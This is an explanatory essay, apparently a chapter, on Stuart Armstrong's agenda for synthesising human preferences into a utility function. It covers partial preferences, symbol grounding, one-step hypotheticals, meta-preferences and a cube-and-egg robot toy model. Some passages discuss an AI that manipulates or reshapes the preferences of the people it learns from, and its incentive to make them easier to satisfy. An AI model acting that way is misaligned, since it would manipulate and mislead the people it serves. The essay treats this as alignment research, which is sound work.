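This practice has norms for what to believe on given evidence, what it is appropriate to want, and what to do given both. Many of these norms are local. For example, looking someone in the eye can express respect, aggression or sexual interest, depending on where the two people are and their relative status. McGeer therefore expects understanding to break down between people who follow different norms. She says that non-autistic people find autistic people as hard to understand as autistic people find them, but she does not test this. The experiments with videos and triangles support only the claim that non-autistic people have difficulty too.

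McGeer also regards values as desires that a person thinks she ought to have and tries to live by, even when other desires are stronger. When someone says what she wants, she is often making up her mind and committing herself rather than reporting a desire she has found in herself. A smoker who says he wants to quit, for example, has committed himself to that desire over his desire to smoke, and his friends will hold him to it.

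This view helps Armstrong's proposal by giving another reason why people's attributions might be accurate. If people shape themselves to be understood, others will understand them, even if their brains did not start out particularly alike. It also suggests that when a learner cannot make sense of somebody, it should ask them and allow that it may have misunderstood.

Another problem for the proposal is that attributing a desire to someone can cause them to have it. Suppose everyone around a girl assumes that she wants to stay at home and raise children. They praise her when she acts accordingly and ask her to explain herself when she doesn't. By twenty she may want it, and she and all her neighbours will agree that she does. Their agreement is accurate, but it can't show that she had the desire before they began, or that she would have kept it without the pressure. McGeer accepts that the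 norms people enforce on each other can be harmful, and mentions norms about gender and norms that support unjust race relations.

A learner that talked to people would join in this practice with its own attributions. Ho, Saxe and Cushman emphasise in *Planning with Theory of Mind* that people use their understanding of others to change minds as well as to predict behaviour. In their example, Harold thinks his favourite food truck is in the north car park, but it has moved to the south. His friend Grace can use her knowledge of his belief to predict that he will walk to the wrong place, or to correct him by telling him to look out of the south window. She could even get him there with a lie about free T-shirts.

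A machine that inferred desires as well as Grace does would have the same choice of methods. It might also change people by accident. If it told the student that she was obviously the sort of person who loves expensive chocolate, she might start to see herself that way and spend accordingly. Her later purchases, her explanations and her friends' opinions of her would then support the machine's guess. To avoid counting its own influence as evidence, the machine would have to give more weight to what she and others said before it shared its guess, and she would need a real chance to correct it.

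## How could a learner find preferences in a person's mental models?

Regret, explanations and other people's opinions are outward signs of what goes on in someone's head. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong admitted that the normative assumptions he had proposed so far looked ad hoc, but he thought each was a way of getting at the mental models people use to judge situations. These models are often only fragments, such as the passing thought "he's being silly" or "I want chocolate now". In a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, he described identifying them as one of the two core parts of his project.

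A learner that could examine a person's mental models would have evidence that her behaviour doesn't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern a learner that knows a person's policy, which specifies what she does in every situation but not how she decides to do it. Two agents with the same policy can reach their decisions through different internal processes.

### A wheel and a bar with nuts

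Armstrong designed a simple agent to show how an agent's internal workings could resolve ambiguities in its behaviour. The agent watches a film scene about a bar of chocolate and then says how much it would spend on the same bar. In one version of the scene, a character wonders what to pay and spins a wheel, which stops at £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character eats the bar, and the viewer sees whether it contains nuts. The agent offers £1 after the low number or the bar without nuts, and £3 after the high number or the bar with nuts.

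The price rises by £2 in both cases, so we cannot tell from the offers whether either rise reflects a bias or a preference. Most people would still say that the wheel biased the agent and that the agent likes nuts.

The agent has two parts. A modeller, M, works out which variables matter in the situation, and an assessor, A, puts a price on things. They produce an offer in four steps:

1. The film, m, and the question, q, go to both M and A.
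2. M sends A the variables it has picked out as important.
3. A sends back a price.
4. M announces that price as the offer.

A receives the film directly in step 1, so something in the film can change the price even if M never mentions it in step 2.

In the human-like version of the agent, M sends only q, the question of what the chocolate is worth, after the wheel scene. The number on the wheel still reaches A through the film and changes the price. After the other scene, M sends both q and n, a variable that records whether the bar has nuts. Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that important variables M does not pass on are irrelevant to the agent's reward function. Under this assumption, the wheel's influence is a bias, and the taste for nuts is probably a preference.

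He also describes a second agent that makes the same offers but has the reverse wiring. Its modeller passes on the number from the wheel but not the nuts.

| Agent | What varies in the film | What M sends to A | Offer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Number on the wheel | The question | £1 or £3 | Bias |
| Human-like | Nuts | The question and the nuts | £1 or £3 | Preference |
| Reversed | Number on the wheel | The question and the number | £1 or £3 | Preference |
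| Reversed | Nuts | The question | £1 or £3 | Bias |

Armstrong accepts that the reversed agent cares about the number and that nuts distort its judgement, but he would not call it human.

The assumption fits the way people talk about bias. Position swayed the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study but seems to have played no part in how they thought about the stockings, so a learner using this assumption would count its influence as error. But the learner would make mistakes in other cases. A woman might be happier in flats with plenty of daylight and never have noticed this. Daylight would raise her rating of a flat without appearing in her model of it, and the learner would dismiss its influence as a bias.

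Even with this assumption, a learner would also have to work out which of the variables that M does pass on reflect a person's beliefs and which reflect her wants. Someone who sees the wheel stop at £100 might think that the film-makers know what luxury chocolate costs. Her modeller would then pass on the number as evidence about the price, even though she doesn't like high numbers.

### Why Alice calls

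Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example in an appendix. Alice is playing Bob at Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is one of the 990 pairs he might have, so on the cards alone her chance of winning is 989/990. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice must now call or fold, and either choice ends the hand.

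She may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice calls, which either of two programs could have made her do:

- The money program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half.
- The love program estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

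The money program computes a 0.999 chance that Alice will win, and she calls in order to win. The love program might put her chance at 0.2, because Bob looks so sure of himself, and she calls in order to lose. Someone who can read the program can tell which motive led her to call.

An observer might also find out whether Alice wants Bob or money by watching her for longer, for example to see how she responds when Bob flirts or what she does if she glimpses his cards. Armstrong agreed in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that this works with people, but only because observers already assume so much about how people behave. One could build an agent that wants Bob but acts in every situation as if it wanted money. Watching this agent would never reveal what it wants, though inspecting its program might.

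Alice's programs are easy to read because a programmer gave the variables helpful names like "P_win". A brain has no such names, so a learner needs a description of preferences before it can look for them there.

### Partial preferences

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposes looking for partial preferences. A partial preference exists in a person's mental model and compares two situations that differ in one respect while everything else stays the same. His examples include "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)", not wanting to go down an alley for fear of muggers, and the thought that something is much worse if there are witnesses.

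He had set out a formal version in *Partial preferences and models*. It divides the variables that describe the world into a foreground, Y, which the person is thinking about, and a background, Z, which she is not. A partial preference picks out two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and holds that

for every z in Z, the world y⁺ + z is better than the world y⁻ + z,

where the plus sign just combines foreground and background into a complete world.

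When someone is deciding whether to run or walk home, the foreground might contain how tired she is, how people will look at her if she runs, and whether she will be in time to meet a friend. If there is a monster behind her, the foreground might contain only the monster. The GDP of Sweden and the position of the space probe Voyager 2 belong to the background. They are irrelevant only within a reasonable range, since she would run if Voyager 2 were about to land on her head. Her beliefs about the background can be badly wrong without affecting the preference. For example, whether she thinks malaria kills thousands of people or millions makes no difference to how she gets home.

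Armstrong later marked this definition as obsolete. He explained in *Toy model piece #1* that it cannot express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is". That thought ranks a range of worlds, but the definition compares only two foreground values.

Each partial preference also has a weight representing how strongly the person holds it. If the quickest way home is through an alley, and she wants to get home early but fears muggers, a learner needs the relative strengths of the two preferences to infer which way she would rather go. The agenda then combines the weighted preferences into one utility function.

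Some fragments, such as Armstrong's example "I'm irrational around them", concern the planner rather than the reward function. If a learner could find thoughts like this as they occur, it would learn where the person herself thinks her behaviour departs from what she wants.

### Looking inside does not remove the choice

The agenda acknowledges that looking for preferences in mental models is a normative assumption. People could define preferences in other ways, and no fact about the world forces them to choose this definition. The theorem about behaviour does not apply to it because a mental model is part of how the brain works, not part of what the person does. The definition also implies that two people who would act identically in every possible situation could still want different things, which some philosophers would reject.

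A learner would still need the assumption even if it knew the brain's wiring completely. Suppose it has a full diagram of an agent and must label some parts "beliefs", some "preferences" and the rest "action selection". Armstrong pointed out that favouring the simplest labelling gives the wrong answer here too. The simplest labelling avoids complicated boundaries by shrinking beliefs and preferences to wires that pass information along and calling everything else action selection. This again describes the agent as an indifferent planner, which acts without wanting anything.

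He proposed ruling out such labellings by adding more of what people mean by these words. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives, and a red face and shouting should count as signs of anger. Adding conditions like these leaves fewer parts of the brain that could absurdly be labelled as preferences.

One reader thought Armstrong was too pessimistic about simplicity, because dividing a program into reusable parts often makes it shorter, and preferences may be one of these parts. For example, when hockey teams change ends after the first period, an observer who has described each team's skills separately from the goal it is attacking only has to change the goal in the description. An observer who hasn't separated them has to describe the team's play again.

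Armstrong replied that the division that gives the shortest description is unlikely to be the one that best isolates preferences, though he granted that it might be and thought the question worth investigating. In his optimistic scenario, a few extra assumptions would let a learner sort a human brain into sensible parts. In his pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled that even many examples would not separate them. The hockey example supports the idea that a learner would find some notion of a goal useful for prediction, but it does not show that the learner would classify anchoring as an error rather than a preference. A learner can predict an anchored offer whichever label it uses.

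### What an internal variable refers to

Even a learner that had found the thought "I wish I was rich" would need to know which brain activity stands for "I" and which for "rich". Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, and it arises in the poker game once the parts of Alice's program lose their helpful names. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong considers a part whose output depends on how confident Bob looks. It seems to estimate how good his cards are. But if Alice thinks Bob often bluffs, she may take his confidence as a sign that his cards are poor, and a fold that looked like an attempt to save money would be an attempt to lose.

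Evidence about the rest of the program can help identify what this part does. If it corrects itself whenever Bob shows his cards and rates Alice's chances higher when her hand is better, it is probably estimating who will win.

The same post describes a harder case from Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a single word as a clue to a card. Bob says "Aquatic", meaning the card "Dolphin", but Alice's program ranks "New York" as closer because the city is on the coast. After each round, the program updates its model of Bob's associations in the wrong direction. Alice might be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or trying to lose with a good one. This is a small example of the reversed planner-reward pair. Armstrong would look at what the faulty part is connected to. If it belongs to a larger model that becomes active whenever Alice sees or thinks about Bob, it is more natural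 to say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

He gave a general test in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. An internal variable X is a symbol for something in the world, x, within a given set of environments if knowing X lets one predict x well in those environments. One measure of this is mutual information,

I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X),

where H(x) is the uncertainty about x in bits and H(x | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known.

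*Syntax vs semantics* replaces his original example, temperature, with detecting an intruder, because people are poor at sensing small temperature differences. Suppose an intruder enters a greenhouse on half of all nights, which gives one bit of uncertainty. A guard looks in and is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not anyone is there. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the guard's belief provides 0.53 bits of information. Suppose somebody then puts mannequins in the greenhouse and the intruders disguise themselves as tables. If the guard's accuracy falls to 60 percent, the belief provides only 0.03 bits. The same brain state that refers well to intruders in an ordinary greenhouse therefore hardly refers to them in this one.

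The set of environments can also leave the meaning ambiguous. If engineers train a neural network on pictures of black cats and white dogs, its output could equally mean "cat" or "black". Only a white cat or a black dog could show which label is better. Armstrong calls the features that vary with a concept in normal experience its "web of connotations". The web around "cat" includes blackness in the training pictures, but in the wider world it includes having paws and not blackness.

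This looseness does little harm for most partial preferences, since people form them about ordinary situations in which the connotations occur together. In other situations, some connotations can be present without the others. Someone who prefers "natural" products usually takes them to be healthy, traditional and non-polluting, though they need not be any of these. In a future where "natural" no longer has a clear meaning, a learner could still apply that person's preferences for health and clean air.

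A critic worried that a machine that copied a person's mental models would also copy her limitations. Armstrong replied with a similar argument, using the example "if someone is drowning, I should help them". Once the machine has learned what drowning and helping are, it can save someone with technology that the person whose models it copied has never heard of. He expected the preference to be strong in central cases of drowning and helping, and weaker in borderline ones.

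A reader of Armstrong's 2019 agenda said that he valued positive conscious experience but had no idea how to tell whether any given physical system had it. Armstrong replied that this was a symbol grounding problem, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it.

### Matching too well

A search for high correlations would go wrong because almost any internal variable will match something in the outside world if the searcher can define that thing freely. If a waterfall were near the greenhouse, one could list every state of the water that occurred while the guard believed there was an intruder, and declare that the belief refers to those states. The match would be perfect but meaningless, because the states were chosen to fit the belief. Armstrong proposes penalising complicated definitions and using only external concepts that make sense on their own.

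Fitting the internal side is just as dangerous. Using only what the guard sees and hears, a very intelligent machine could calculate whether there was an intruder far better than the guard can, but the result would be the machine's belief, not the guard's. Similarly, a learner could assemble a combination of a woman's brain signals that predicted her future satisfaction better than any of her thoughts did, and mistake it for a preference she holds.

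The learner therefore has to choose its candidates on other grounds. It might look at which states become active when someone hears the question "are you feeling hot?" and when she answers yes. It can then test how well those states track the temperature. Correlation is useful for checking a proposed match, but a learner that kept adjusting both sides of the match until they agreed would be overfitting.

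### Short questions about imagined situations

At any moment a person has very few mental models in mind, and most of her preferences are not in them. Asking her a question is the obvious way to bring a preference to mind, but questions can also create or change preferences, and a long conversation can change them a great deal.

The 2019 agenda therefore defines a person's basic preferences at a given time by her responses to one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions about imagined situations that leave her close to her normal state of mind. A question can open with "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but not with a long description that wins her over as she listens. The agenda would also give less weight to answers about very unfamiliar situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because the usual connotations may no longer hold.

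Starting each question from her normal state keeps small shifts in her attitudes from adding up. Suppose a question can shift her attitude to something by at most one point on a scale of 100. Fifty questions in a row, each building on the previous answer, could move her by 50 points. If each question instead applies to her as she was before any of them, no answer is off by more than one point. A machine could not reset her between questions, so for most hypotheticals it would have to predict what she would have said. Armstrong accepts that the full definition involves millions of preferences that nobody ever observes.

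Some short questions still prompt a lot of thought. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives an example from the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral. Ten firefighters could save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, but there is a 10 percent chance that all of them would die. Anyone who takes this seriously will consult several mental models before answering, so their answer will combine several preferences. The agenda distinguishes such answers from those that come from a single model.

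Conditional preferences could allow long persuasion again. A person may sincerely want to adopt any view for which she hears a convincing argument, and a questioner could then claim that she has agreed to a week of arguing. The agenda therefore accepts a conditional preference only if a short stream of information could meet its condition without much risk of manipulation.

Keeping questions short limits what a badly motivated machine can do, but it does not remove the machine's incentive to make the person easier to satisfy. The agenda relies on separate methods to remove that incentive.

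Even a short hypothetical can influence the answer, because anchoring needs only one number. Asking "Would you pay $88 for these chocolates?" may raise the price the student names next. A learner could word the question in several ways, first predicting her answer to each. If her answers stay the same, it has some reason to think the preference existed before the question. If they change with the wording, as the prices in the chocolate experiment followed the digits, there may be no exact preference to find. One reader raised a more general doubt, that the agenda assumed people's mental models existed before anyone asked about them.

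### What anyone can read from a brain today

A critic in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not identify people's mental models now and would not be able to in ten years. The critic also noted that when a person thinks about someone else, her brain models what the other person wants. Even with better scanners, a learner would need a rule for telling those modeled wants from the thinker's own.

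Armstrong was fairly sure that neuroscience could establish some things, such as that people are truthful when they call anchoring a bias. But he conceded that reading mental models from the brain was still among "science fiction superpowers". Despite these objections, the critic was more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values. Under the agenda, which came a few months later, direct reading would still have to wait for a much better form of functional MRI, a scanning method that tracks blood flow in the brain.

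In functional MRI studies, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tends to rise with how much people want what they are looking at. But this kind of signal resembles the assessor's answer in Armstrong's agent, which is £3 both after the high number and after the nuts. To tell bias from taste, a learner would need the message the modeller sent beforehand. It would also need evidence that the brain has anything like a separate modeller and assessor, which Armstrong assumes in his example.

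Cheaper bodily signals, such as the pupil size that Grassi and colleagues measured, are weaker still. Cognitive modelling, which fits a formula to someone's choices, has done better, as in Morris and colleagues' 2025 study of rental homes. But the researchers had to decide in advance which attributes could matter, and the method measures what influences a choice, whether or not the person would count it as a reason. If a random number in the home descriptions had influenced people's choices, the formula would have given it a weight, just as it did for the kitchen.

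### Indirect measurements

For now, a learner has to work with outward signs. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists two kinds besides direct access to a person's mental models. The first is regret and surprise, which show that events differed from what someone's model led her to expect or want. The second is certain statements that, in certain circumstances, can count as roughly true reports of what is in the model. Armstrong would trust what a sober, relaxed person confides to an impersonal computer more than what an insecurely employed worker says on stage in front of the whole office.

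Under the definition of a partial preference, these regrets and explanations become measurements of the person's internal model, and the learner can ask when those measurements are wrong. When a person lies, for example, their statement differs from their internal model. If a new kind of situation makes such a difference likely, the learner has a reason to distrust the statement even if nobody has warned it about that situation.

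A learner can also use explanations that miss what caused a choice. The shoppers who left position out of their explanations failed to identify what had influenced them, but the omission is evidence that position was missing from their mental model of the stockings. An experiment can show that a factor influences people, and their explanations can then suggest whether they were treating it as a reason. Under Armstrong's assumption about the modeller, an influence that isn't in the person's model is a bias.

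Silence is not conclusive. Suppose a learner knows that some factor sways a person and thinks it equally likely that the factor is or isn't in her model. If it is, she will mention it 80 percent of the time. If it isn't, she will mention it 10 percent of the time, perhaps because it sounds plausible. When she says nothing about it, the probability that it is in her model falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 18 percent.

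If the factor is embarrassing, she may mention it only 30 percent of the time even when she is aware of it. The probability after her silence is then 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or 44 percent, so the learner has found out little. An employer who avoids hiring older people and never mentions age could be biased without knowing it, or could be hiding a conscious preference.

A colleague's opinion can help in cases like this because she has less reason to protect him. But if she shares his theories about hiring, her opinion is not an independent measurement.

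*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a reader's response, expresses doubt that anyone should specify so many of these parts by hand. It compares the agenda to early ideas about neural networks, when people expected the networks' internals to resemble human logic more than they did, and suggests leaving some of the problems to large models and computing power. A large model could well learn better than any engineer which statements to trust in which settings. But it would represent what it had learned in its own internal variables, and someone would still have to work out which of those, if any, represented what the person wants.

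## How does Armstrong's research agenda build one utility function from many preferences?

A learner that had found thousands of a woman's partial preferences, and knew how strongly she holds each one, still could not plan her week, because some of them conflict and most cover only familiar situations. In his research agenda, published in June 2019 as version 0.9, Armstrong proposes a way to combine such preferences. His goal is a single utility function, U_H, that scores every possible outcome and adequately represents what a person, H, prefers at a given time.

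Armstrong estimated a more than 10 percent chance that this route could lead to a safe AI, and a 95 percent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches. He thought finding partial preferences was the tricky part and combining them looked fairly doable. But he told the Future of Life Institute that people tend to have strong opinions about how to combine them, because they can see how the pieces might fit together and would often prefer a different arrangement.

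### Why a utility function?

Human preferences are far from being a utility function. Armstrong says he wants to turn them into one for stability, not for mathematical elegance.

Armstrong gives the example of someone who trades a chocolate mousse for a cherry pie and the cherry pie for a maple pie. If she would also trade the maple pie for the mousse, she will eventually notice the cycle and stop. She ends up with the maple pie if she starts with the mousse, and with the mousse if she starts with the cherry pie, so the result depends on what she was offered first. If a powerful machine served preferences like these, the order of events would decide much larger matters.

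Armstrong also expects people to move towards utility functions regardless of what anyone builds, because people with inconsistent preferences lose value pointlessly and will get better at changing their own minds. He points to investment bankers, some of whom have largely trained themselves to maximise expected money. If human preferences are going to become stable anyway, he would rather choose a stable version that resembles the present ones than let them drift into one. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between agents or situations than other kinds of goal.

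Armstrong doesn't think that combining preferences into a utility function loses much in principle, because the function can be as complicated as anyone likes. A strict rule-follower, for instance, has a function that gives 1 for obeying every rule and 0 for breaking any. Armstrong concedes that such a function behaves more like a constraint than an ordinary trade-off. The combined function, U_H, must also depend on the history of the world, because people have preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead.

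If nearly any set of preferences can be written as a utility function, choosing that form determines very little about what U_H will contain. The steps used to build U_H must determine the rest.

Some people doubt that a utility function is the right form for human preferences. One reader of the agenda imagined a designer who wants a robot to accept correction and has a detector that scores ways of making decisions. To turn this detector into a utility function over outcomes, the designer has to add a conversion at each end, and each conversion can introduce more errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that most approaches to alignment, including the methods that train chatbots on human ratings, assume a utility or reward function can model human preferences well. It challenges this assumption, partly because some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't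 be measured on a common scale.

### Constructing preferences rather than discovering them

Armstrong says he is synthesising the utility function U_H rather than learning it. Some moral theories hold that a correct U_H exists, but he knows of none that offers a workable way to find it, and he thinks building a machine on the assumption that a correct U_H exists would be very dangerous.

A reader pointed out that the machine would then have no "actual preferences" to check its answer against, and Armstrong agreed. The reader worried about having to tell people this at the start of every explanation. A milder wording from the same exchange was that people have no *consistent* preferences, so the machine looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

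If there is no correct answer, the procedure needs some other standard. Armstrong had proposed one in early 2018 in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, where he argued that people had tried to resolve human values too elegantly. Some theories are complete but ignore most of what people care about, such as those that count only pleasure. Other work is thorough but covers a tiny part of the problem, such as the many papers on whether to divert a runaway trolley. He aimed for a resolution that was complete and merely adequate. It should not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value she has should strongly influence the result unless her other values weigh strongly against it.

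Armstrong distrusts reflective equilibrium, the state that people reach by revising their preferences and meta-preferences until the two agree. Someone who cares about nothing is already in perfect equilibrium, so consistency alone cannot show that a person's values have survived the revision. A person who keeps adjusting could end up very far from where she began. Armstrong wants a result that is both consistent and close to the person's original preferences.

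### The earlier version

The 2018 post uses the example of someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. The machine estimates a weight for each value from signs such as his sometimes eating bacon, feeling sad about gaining weight, and taking steps to avoid bacon. Each value also endorses certain rewards to some degree. The machine multiplies weights by endorsements, adds up the results for each reward, and maximises the total.

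Armstrong noticed that opposing a desire differs from wanting its opposite. Suppose a man's wish to be slim has a strength of 3, and he also thinks "I'm not worried about my weight", which counts against that wish with a strength of 4. Subtraction gives −1, and a machine that used this total would try to make him fat. Armstrong never lets the total fall below zero, so the man's lack of worry can cancel his wish to be slim but not reverse it. The 2019 version uses the same rule.

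The 2018 and 2019 versions differ most over questions the person has never considered, such as whether the man objects to liposuction. He will be against it if told that "lazy people can cheat by" having it, but will not mind if told that "efficient people can optimise by" having it. In 2018 Armstrong wanted the machine to predict what the man would come to think in many possible futures and take the average, using only futures in which the man considered the matter and nobody had unduly influenced him. Armstrong said that defining those futures was vitally important and admitted that he had no definition. The 2019 agenda mostly avoids needing one by relying on one-step hypotheticals, which concern what the person would say now if asked.

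### From fragments to a weighted sum

The 2019 construction starts by grouping similar partial preferences. Without this step, the utility function U_H could agree with all of a person's partial preferences and have no useful implications for anything else. For example, a woman's preference for going to the cinema with Alan on Friday belongs with her other preferences about films and friends. Armstrong expects ordinary machine learning to do the grouping, and he suggests that a person's meta-preferences could supply some of the labels. Someone who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and if that wish is strong, it might make sense to sort her preferences by whether they fit that wish.

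Next, the agenda extends each group of preferences to every possible situation, though still in only one respect. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general aversion to pain, violence, violation and theft, but it still wouldn't cover music. Extension gets harder as situations get stranger. For example, if virtual reality gave people a real feeling of company, it is unclear whether an evening there would count as being with a friend. Armstrong later worked on this kind of problem under the name concept extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes it as extending an AI's concepts sensibly to situations where things are different, such as when a system that can recognise hot dogs meets a new combination of sausage and bread.

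Beliefs matter at this stage too. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the procedure records "being happy" and "being respected" as what he wants. If he is wrong about this, a machine following U_H would steer him away from her. De Font-Reaulx left open whether a machine should serve a preference that rests on a false belief. Armstrong answers that it should serve the aims behind that preference.

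The extended preferences then need a common scale. Armstrong said he had failed to find a scaling method with every property he wanted. In 2019 he was using one that gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. The procedure then multiplies each preference by its weight and adds the results.

In an example with invented numbers, a woman chooses between four evenings. Her preference for company, measured in hours, has a weight of 2, and her preference for chocolate, measured in grams, has a weight of 3.

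| Evening | Company | Normalised | Chocolate | Normalised | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film with a friend | 4 hours | 1 | 0 g | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Film alone | 0 hours | −1 | 0 g | −0.6 | −3.8 |
| At home with a big bar | 0 hours | −1 | 40 g | 1 | 1.0 |
| Film with a friend and a small bar | 4 hours | 1 | 20 g | 0.2 | 2.6 |

She cares more about chocolate than company, yet the evening with the most chocolate ranks second. Armstrong relies on this effect to deal with most contradictions between preferences. He thinks preferences are very rarely so opposed that no compromise exists, and that a weighted sum will find the compromise without anyone designing it. His own example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

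### Preferences about who one is

Addition works less well for preferences about oneself. Armstrong wants some humans to understand black holes, which is a preference about the world. He also wants to understand them himself, which is an identity preference, meaning a preference about the sort of person he is.

Armstrong would like to reduce both poverty and the risk of human extinction, and he would not mind working on only one of them if that did the most good. He would also like to be generous and to read, but he would complain if a machine worked out that his total satisfaction was highest when he never read again.

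To prevent this, identity preferences can be combined with a smooth minimum, which gives most weight to whichever preference is doing worst. Let G be how well his life satisfies his wish to be generous, and R how well it satisfies his wish to read. With equal weights, one form of the smooth minimum is

S = (e^(−G) × G + e^(−R) × R) / (e^(−G) + e^(−R)).

Adding G and R favours a life with G = 0 and R = 6 over one with G = R = 2.5, by 6 to 5. The smooth minimum gives the first life about 0.01 and the second 2.5, so it favours the life that keeps some of both.

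By default, Armstrong combines identity preferences separately from other preferences as a precaution, because they seem more fragile and a plain sum could easily wipe one out. He thinks that the rate at which a person would trade one preference for another should ultimately decide how they combine, and that this would let the procedure treat all preferences alike.

### Meta-preferences as changes of weight

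Many people also want their preferences to be different. The agenda uses a meta-preference like "I want to be more generous" to raise or lower the weights of the preferences it applies to, rather than adding it to the sum as one more preference to satisfy. It then recalculates the sum with the new weights.

By default, Armstrong's agenda does not favour long-term preferences over short-term ones, so a wish to be thin has no advantage over a wish for the cake on the table. But many people have a meta-preference for putting the long term first, which will shift the balance away from the cake if it is strong enough. A weak meta-preference may not prevail. For example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

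For this to work, the meta-preferences have to be ordered so that each one refers only to preferences below it. Preferences that refer to themselves, directly or through other preferences, need separate treatment.

The top level contains preferences about the synthesis itself, such as a philosopher might have for giving higher-order preferences more weight. Armstrong lets these preferences change the method but not dictate the result, so he accepts "simple preferences should get extra weight" and rejects "U_H should be simple". *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises the procedure as sorting the preferences by level, combining them from the top down, and updating the procedure after each level.

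No preference has yet had a chance to change the method that combines the first level, so Armstrong uses the standard method there, even for people whose preferences oppose it. He put defaults like this throughout the agenda so that the process always reaches an answer, but people with strong meta-preferences can override many of them.

### A repair to the addition

A few months later Armstrong found that normalising and adding gives bad results when preferences overlap. In *Toy model piece #5* he considers an agent with five partial preferences, all of weight 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D, and B over E. Under the old method, each preference adds half a point to the better option and takes half a point from the worse one. A wins both of its comparisons, so it scores 1. B wins three and loses one, so it also scores 1. The agent prefers A to B, but its utility function gives them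 the same score because B was compared with more options that are worse. Adding a preference for B over another option, F, would put B ahead of A.

The replacement treats each preference as if it were a spring between two options. A preference of weight w tries to hold the better option exactly w above the worse one. Where the preferences conflict, no utility function can satisfy them all, so the method chooses the one that strains them least. For preferences that each compare two options, it minimises the sum of

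w × (w − [U(better) − U(worse)])².

The weight appears twice because it represents two things. *Toy model piece #5* explains that a low weight means both that the person only slightly prefers one option to the other and that she does not care much about ranking them correctly. Armstrong thinks these generally go together in humans, though they might not in other agents.

In the example, the preferences for A over B and for B over C each have a target gap of 1 point, which would put A two points above C. The direct preference for A over C has a target gap of only 1. Strain is least when the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both ⅔, which puts A 1⅓ points above C. B is now below A, and D and E are each one point below B.

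### A robot that sorts cubes and eggs

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong then applied the whole procedure to an invented agent. He had wanted to use a real machine-learning system with several overlapping and slightly contradictory models, but could not find one that was transparent enough.

Armstrong's agent is a robot in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt. Red cubes and blue eggs appear on the belt, which carries them one square to the right at each time step and eventually out of the room. The robot can pick them up and put them in the bins, one of which is for cubes and another for eggs. Armstrong imagines that sloppy training left the robot with the same preferences about eggs as about cubes, but weaker, so most of the weights for eggs are 3 lower than those for cubes.

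| The robot prefers an object to be | Weight for cubes | Weight for eggs |
|---|---|---|
| in the right bin rather than the wrong one | 20 | 17 |
| in the right bin rather than on the floor | 12 | 9 |
| on the floor rather than in the wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| on the floor rather than on the belt | 2 | 0 |
| on the belt rather than one square further right | 1 | 1 |

The fourth weight for eggs would be 2 − 3 = −1, but weights cannot be negative, so the robot has no such preference about eggs.

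The first three weights for cubes contradict each other. If the right bin is 12 better than the floor and the floor is 12 better than the wrong bin, the right bin ought to be 24 better than the wrong one, but the robot puts the difference at 20. To find the compromise, give the floor a value of 0, the right bin u and the wrong bin −u. The strain is then

20 × (20 − 2u)² + 12 × (12 − u)² + 12 × (12 − u)²,

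which is smallest at u = 10.46. The same calculation for eggs gives 8.60. So the robot's first utility function awards 10.46 for each cube in the right bin and 8.60 for each egg, and takes away the same amounts for mistakes.

The next step applies two meta-preferences. One, with a weight of 1, is that the robot's preferences about cubes and eggs should mirror each other. It moves each bin weight by 1 towards its counterpart, so the weights for cubes fall to 19, 11 and 11 and those for eggs rise to 18, 10 and 10. Recalculating gives about 9.84 for a cube and 9.22 for an egg. A weight of 1.5 or more would have closed the original gap of 3 between the cube and egg weights, making a cube and an egg worth about 9.53 each.

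The other meta-preference, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It completely removes the two preferences about the belt, whose weights are 2 and 1, even though losing a cube off the end of the belt had lowered the robot's reward by 4.44, more than twice the meta-preference's weight. This is because a meta-preference acts on the weights that go into the calculation, regardless of the size of the rewards that come out.

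The robot might also have a view about the synthesis. Its answers vary with the wording of a question, so each of the weights above is an average over many wordings. Suppose it wants uncertain preferences to count for less, and reduces each weight by the spread in its answers. A cube is then worth 9 and an egg 8.40. How far these values replace the earlier ones depends on how strong the robot's wish is relative to a default weight for the standard method. If the two were equal, the result would presumably lie halfway between. The robot's preferences don't determine that default weight, so the designer has to pick it.

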